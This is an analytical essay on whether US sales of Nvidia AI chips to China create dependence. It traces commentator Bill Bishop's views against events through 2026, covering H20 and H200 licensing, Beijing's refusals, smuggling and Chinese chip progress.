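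## Why did he think selling Nvidia chips would not keep China dependent?

Bishop thought that the Party, not the companies buying the chips, would decide how long China used Nvidia's products, and that Xi Jinping had already told officials to prepare to do without them. In 2026 Beijing did turn away most of the H200s Washington had licensed. But Chinese labs still train their best models on Nvidia hardware, and Washington never approved the chip Bishop had picked as the test of his view.

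### The case for selling

Developers who use Nvidia's chips write their code for CUDA, Nvidia's software platform. A company with years of CUDA code would have to rewrite and retest much of it to move to CANN, Huawei's equivalent. Developers who stay with Nvidia also aren't finding bugs in CANN or building tools for it. In July 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told CNBC that Washington wanted to sell China enough chips for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack". He added that China would not get even America's third-best product.

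David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, was more concerned with Huawei. He supported H200 sales as a way to bring American competition to Huawei's home market, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025). Jensen Huang wanted American technology to be the world's standard, and estimated that China could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia in 2025 alone. In April 2026 he still argued that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). Ben Thompson, whose team helps make Bishop's podcast, also disagreed with Bishop and called the H200 approval "A Good Decision" in Stratechery.

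Lock-in of this kind is real, and Chinese commentators worry about it. *Acceleration or Autonomy?*, Wang and Delach's survey of Chinese writing on the H200, cites, for example, a warning in a July 2025 *People's Daily* interview that Nvidia uses CUDA to keep its customers. Beijing and Lutnick therefore agreed on how dependence would work. That was a problem for Lutnick's plan, because Beijing could refuse the chips.

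### Bishop's reply

The Financial Times had reported that Chinese leaders found Lutnick's remarks insulting. Bishop thought the remarks had mostly helped people who already favored "ripping the Nvidia band-aid off", including the security services and Huawei (*No Nvidia H20 China sales; AI chip capacity*, 28 August 2025).

Bishop thought too many people were dismissing what Xi had said in April at a Politburo study session on AI. Xi told the Party's two dozen or so top leaders to concentrate resources on high-end chips and basic software, and to build an "independent, controllable" AI hardware and software system. Bishop took this as an order that ministries and companies would compete to carry out.

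Xi gave no deadline, though, so an official could work towards Chinese chips for 2030 while still approving purchases of American ones. When the H200 became available in December 2025, officials discussed treating purchases as a temporary remedy for the shortage of training chips, with each company's quota tied to how many Chinese chips it bought, according to Geopolitechs' *To Buy or Not to Buy?*. The April speech was therefore a poor guide to whether China would buy Nvidia chips in a given year, but a better guide to the terms on which it would buy them.

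Bishop expected companies that preferred Nvidia to go along with this because "Party and security forces matter more than market forces or corporate preferences," and he gave three precedents. Jack Ma and Alibaba had not wanted to go into "the regulatory meat grinder", but in November 2020 regulators stopped the share listing of Ma's payments company, Ant Group, two days before trading was due to start. Other internet platforms had not wanted "rectification", the Party's term for forcing an industry to change its behaviour. Tutoring companies had not wanted to lose their industry, but Beijing largely destroyed it in July 2021 by banning profits from teaching school subjects.

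These cases are good evidence that Beijing will accept large commercial losses, but weaker evidence that it can replace a product. Officials can't produce a good training chip by decree, the way they can close a tutoring company. Huawei engineers were working inside Chinese AI labs in August 2025 to fix performance problems, according to TBPN Digest, and the labs were accepting delays. Slow training chips also set back AI, which Xi cared about more than any national goal hurt by Alibaba's lost revenue.

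Bishop thought that H20 sales would keep Chinese AI companies competitive until Chinese chips were good enough, and that Beijing would then push Nvidia out. He therefore expected the United States to gain little lasting influence from the sales.

### The "China Fantasy"

Bishop called the plan to keep China "addicted" to Nvidia "just another variant of the 'China Fantasy'". The phrase comes from the title of a 2007 book by the journalist James Mann, who argued that American leaders had been wrong to assure the public that trade would gradually make China democratic. In both cases, Americans expected trade to produce a political result that the Chinese Communist Party was determined to prevent.

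The comparison is a little unfair to Lutnick, who needed China only to keep buying American chips, not to become more liberal. China had kept buying them for more than a decade after its leaders began trying to replace them. In September Bishop answered that the argument had a long history of failing for technologies that Beijing considered strategic. Bishop was probably right about Beijing's intentions, but China had not yet produced a substitute.

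Another explanation for Beijing's reluctance depends much less on Xi. Washington had stopped H20 sales without warning in April 2025, leaving Chinese companies that had planned around the chip exposed. The state newspaper *Economic Daily*, cited by Wang and Delach, argued that temporarily loosening controls could not repair the trust that such changes had destroyed. The Chinese technology commentator Xiang Ligang, quoted by Geopolitechs, complained that the United States could approve sales one day and ban them the next. If this unpredictability was the main problem, a steady policy of sales might once have worked, but by late 2025 no American official could credibly promise one.

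Sacks's argument about Huawei has a different weakness, which is that Nvidia can take customers from Huawei only if Huawei has chips left to sell. According to Geopolitechs, a semiconductor consultant told Caixin that Chinese cloud companies needed at least 4 million AI chips, while Cambricon, a leading Chinese designer, had shipped 70,000 to 80,000 in 2025. He expected the H200 to have little short-term effect on Chinese chipmakers, though it might deepen reliance on Nvidia's software over time. If those figures are right, American sales in 2026 would mostly have added to China's computing power.

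### The test he set himself

On the day of Bishop's August issue, Nvidia reported no H20 sales to customers in China that quarter. Beijing had summoned the company in July over alleged security "backdoors" and was discouraging purchases. Bishop believed this was real pressure to get rid of American chips, but Beijing would have behaved in much the same way if it were negotiating for something better.

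Bishop said he would change his mind if Washington approved a less powerful Blackwell chip and Chinese companies bought it in bulk. In that case, he said, the fuss about the H20 had been "more of a ploy" and "my take is wrong". If Chinese officials discouraged that chip too, he thought it would be hard to see how Nvidia's business in China could recover.

Three weeks later the Financial Times reported that the internet regulator had told companies to stop testing the RTX Pro 6000D, another Nvidia chip made for China, and to cancel their orders. Regulators had concluded that Chinese processors were as good as anything Nvidia could legally sell there. In *Nvidia and China; EU and rare earth magnets; US-China* (2025), Bishop asked why, in that case, officials would want the money to go to an American company. He still could not tell whether Beijing was refusing all Nvidia chips or only the weak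 ones. He called this a "binary situation" for Nvidia, in which either Beijing was bargaining or the market was closed.

By 29 October he had moved slightly towards the bargaining explanation. Trump had said he would discuss the B30A with Xi. In *Xi-Trump meeting; US to sell Nvidia B30A chips to China?* (2025), Bishop endorsed a paper opposing the sale by the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. According to the paper, the chip was more than twelve times as powerful as the H20, and Huawei did not expect to match it before the end of 2028. Bishop wrote that he did not know what Beijing would do but, if he had to bet, would put the odds of a ploy "slightly higher" than those of full closure.

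The test was useful because it could have proved Bishop wrong about why Beijing had refused the H20, but it could not have shown whether selling chips keeps China dependent. Beijing might have refused the H20 to get a better chip, bought a million of those and still replaced Nvidia five years later. Bishop's two outcomes also left out buying some chips under a quota, which Beijing was about to discuss.

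Washington then approved the H200, a big improvement on the H20 but well short of the B30A. Bishop's podcast notes for that week, in Sinocism's *Trump’s Plan to Sell Advanced Chips to China*, include "searching for arguments in support of this policy change". In *Central Economic Work Conference concludes; Five Musts and Eight Key Tasks* (2025), he warned that the way Washington was selling the chips could deter Beijing from buying them. The White House had announced a "security inspection" in the United States, which he thought was a charade to let the government collect its 25% as a tariff. He wrote that the more paranoid parts of the Chinese system might believe the Americans would install backdoors during the inspection, and that if the National Security Agency carried it out, China might buy fewer chips than Nvidia hoped.

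On the same day, Sacks conceded that the plan was in trouble. "They're rejecting our chips," he said.

### Did he change his mind in February 2026?

On 10 February Bishop told TBPN that China had not wanted the H20, because its own chips were adequate for inference, but that it needed the H200 for training. He expected officials to control who could order the H200 and to make buyers take Chinese chips as well. He thought some state-owned companies and labs would probably avoid it for security reasons.

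This changed how he explained China's refusal of the H20. In August he had read it as a decision to break with Nvidia, but by February it looked to him more like a judgement that this particular chip was not worth having. He also no longer assumed that the refusal had to be either a ploy or a sign that the market was closed. His conclusion that chip sales would not keep China dependent still held, because a government that buys foreign chips to fill a gap, and makes the buyers support local suppliers too, is planning for the gap to close.

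Evidence from China supports the distinction he drew. A cloud company's representative told Caixin that Chinese chips had only reached the H20's level and that the H200 was undoubtedly the best commercial option, while another said Chinese chips were already suitable for some inference work. But Bishop seems to have overestimated how much the need for training chips would influence Beijing.

### How many H200s did China take?

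Very few H200 chips reached China in the first seven months, and both governments were responsible. In mid-January, anonymous sources told Reuters that Beijing had ordered customs officers to block the chips, according to Trivium China's *Will China block H200 imports or not?* (2026). Early in the year Beijing also authorised 400,000 of them for Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, according to Wang and Delach, but the companies had not ordered them. The State Department was also holding up American licences while it pressed for tighter conditions.

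On 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had sold no H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). Brookings' *Ball game's over* found that this was still true in mid-May and blamed Beijing's objections. Trump said that month that China's self-sufficiency strategy was blocking purchases, according to Caixin Global's *Nvidia Still Not Sure It Can Sell H200 Chips in China* (2026).

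Beijing loosened its block in August. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that ByteDance and Tencent had received the first sizeable deliveries under import licences that officials granted case by case, but that most of the chips had to stay outside the mainland. Hong Kong was the obvious place to keep them, but it lacked the electricity to run them, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China, ByteDance and Tencent take deliveries*.

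*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, reports that Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed Hopper products to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. Several big internet companies had each obtained about 10,000 H200s, while about 600,000 more sat in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large-scale imports. On 17 November Colette Kress, then interim chief executive, said Nvidia was no longer shipping the chips to China. She did not say why, or whether shipments would resume.

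The reported Hong Kong stockpile of 600,000 chips is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts. If $2.4 billion had paid for that many, each would have cost $4,000, far below the going price of roughly $25,000. At that price, the money would have bought about 100,000 chips. Either the stockpile was smaller than Reuters' sources believed or Nvidia had not yet counted most of it as sold. Mainland China probably had tens of thousands of the chips, while the consultant put the need in the millions.

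Bishop therefore predicted Beijing's behaviour better in August than in his October bet or his February interview. Chinese officials discouraged bulk purchases of a chip that Chinese companies badly wanted and could not replace. His exact test has not been settled, because Beijing might still accept a Blackwell chip, and Congress may soon prevent Trump from offering one.

### Huang's access and the missing review

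Bishop objected both to these decisions and to how Washington made them. Normally, officials from several departments review a sensitive export and can object. According to TBPN Digest, he said in August 2025 that Huang had avoided that process by going straight to Trump and Sacks. He estimated that Nvidia spent only about $1 million on conventional lobbying, because Huang's own visits mattered far more. He added that the administration had fired the staff who handled export controls, leaving no formal national security review.

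The best evidence for this complaint is what Commerce Secretary Lutnick told CNBC in December, that the H200 decision had come out of conversations between Trump and Huang. Bishop took this as an admission that Lutnick had been "out of the loop". But the State Department's delays in early 2026, which Bishop mentioned to TBPN, suggest that officials could still slow a decision after Trump had made it.

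The two men have since become closer. *Welcome to the Trump-Nvidia-China-AI Hyper-Spectacle* (Webster, 2026) recounts that Huang got his job back in November 2026 after Trump intervened. A bad process doesn't prove that the policy was wrong, but it meant that nobody had to explain to sceptical colleagues how China could be made dependent on Nvidia chips when its government had already heard the plan on television.

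### The leaks

Bishop told TBPN that the US restrictions were "not a clean set of controls by any means". He cited a report that DeepSeek was training its next model on Blackwell chips it was not supposed to have, and said Chinese companies could use as many of Nvidia's best chips as they wanted in overseas data centres.

The evidence of smuggling has grown since then, but estimates of its scale vary widely. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit trade, traced 50 shipments of restricted Nvidia chips through Vietnam, India and Malaysia to Hong Kong and China, worth about $13.4 million in total. The research group Epoch AI describes a much larger case, in which American prosecutors accused Supermicro employees of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia chips to a company that sent them on to China. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) give the highest figure in *No Red Flags*, where they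 say their data show that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. If each chip and its cooling use 1.5 to 2 kilowatts, that is 750,000 to a million chips. Even a quarter of that would exceed the number of licensed H200s that Beijing let in.

Renting was legal, and Bishop criticized it especially harshly. In October 2025 he called it a "crazy loophole" and blamed lobbyists, lawyers and "feckless legislators" for keeping it open. He predicted it would stay open for the foreseeable future, but BIS moved to close it 13 months later.

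Beijing could turn the H200 away partly because these leaks gave Chinese labs other ways to use better chips. Every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Grace Blackwell chips, according to Technopolis News, although an export lawyer it quotes thinks this may have happened in data centres abroad. So China could protect Huawei's market at home while its labs used Nvidia chips elsewhere. The labs did remain dependent on Nvidia for training, as Lutnick had hoped, but the sales that he said would create this dependence contributed very little to it.

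### How far have Chinese chips come?

The division between training and inference that Bishop described in February has become clearer. ChinaTalk's *DeepSeek V4* reported that DeepSeek trained V4, its flagship model of April 2026, on Nvidia chips. Huawei confirmed that its Ascend systems could run the model. CFR's *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* noted that DeepSeek had optimised V4 for inference on Ascend, reportedly because Beijing told it to. Each leading model that runs well on Ascend makes inference less dependent on CUDA, Nvidia's software platform.

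Quantity is a bigger problem. In December 2025 the consultant Caixin interviewed estimated Ascend chip shipments at 500,000 to 1 million, but said they depended heavily on government-driven demand and that cloud companies bought only a very small share. Another analyst quoted by Geopolitechs cited the research firm Bernstein's forecast that Chinese production capacity would not expand much until around 2027.

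According to *Nvidia, Jensen Huang & China Chip Smuggling Explained with Jing Yang* (Leong, 2026), DeepSeek and its rival Moonshot now have more money than they can find computing power to spend it on. If the new limits on renting computing power overseas work, both companies will have a stronger case for asking Beijing to release the H200s held in Hong Kong. If Beijing still refused, it would hurt China much more than refusing the H20 did, and would be much better evidence for Bishop's August 2025 argument.
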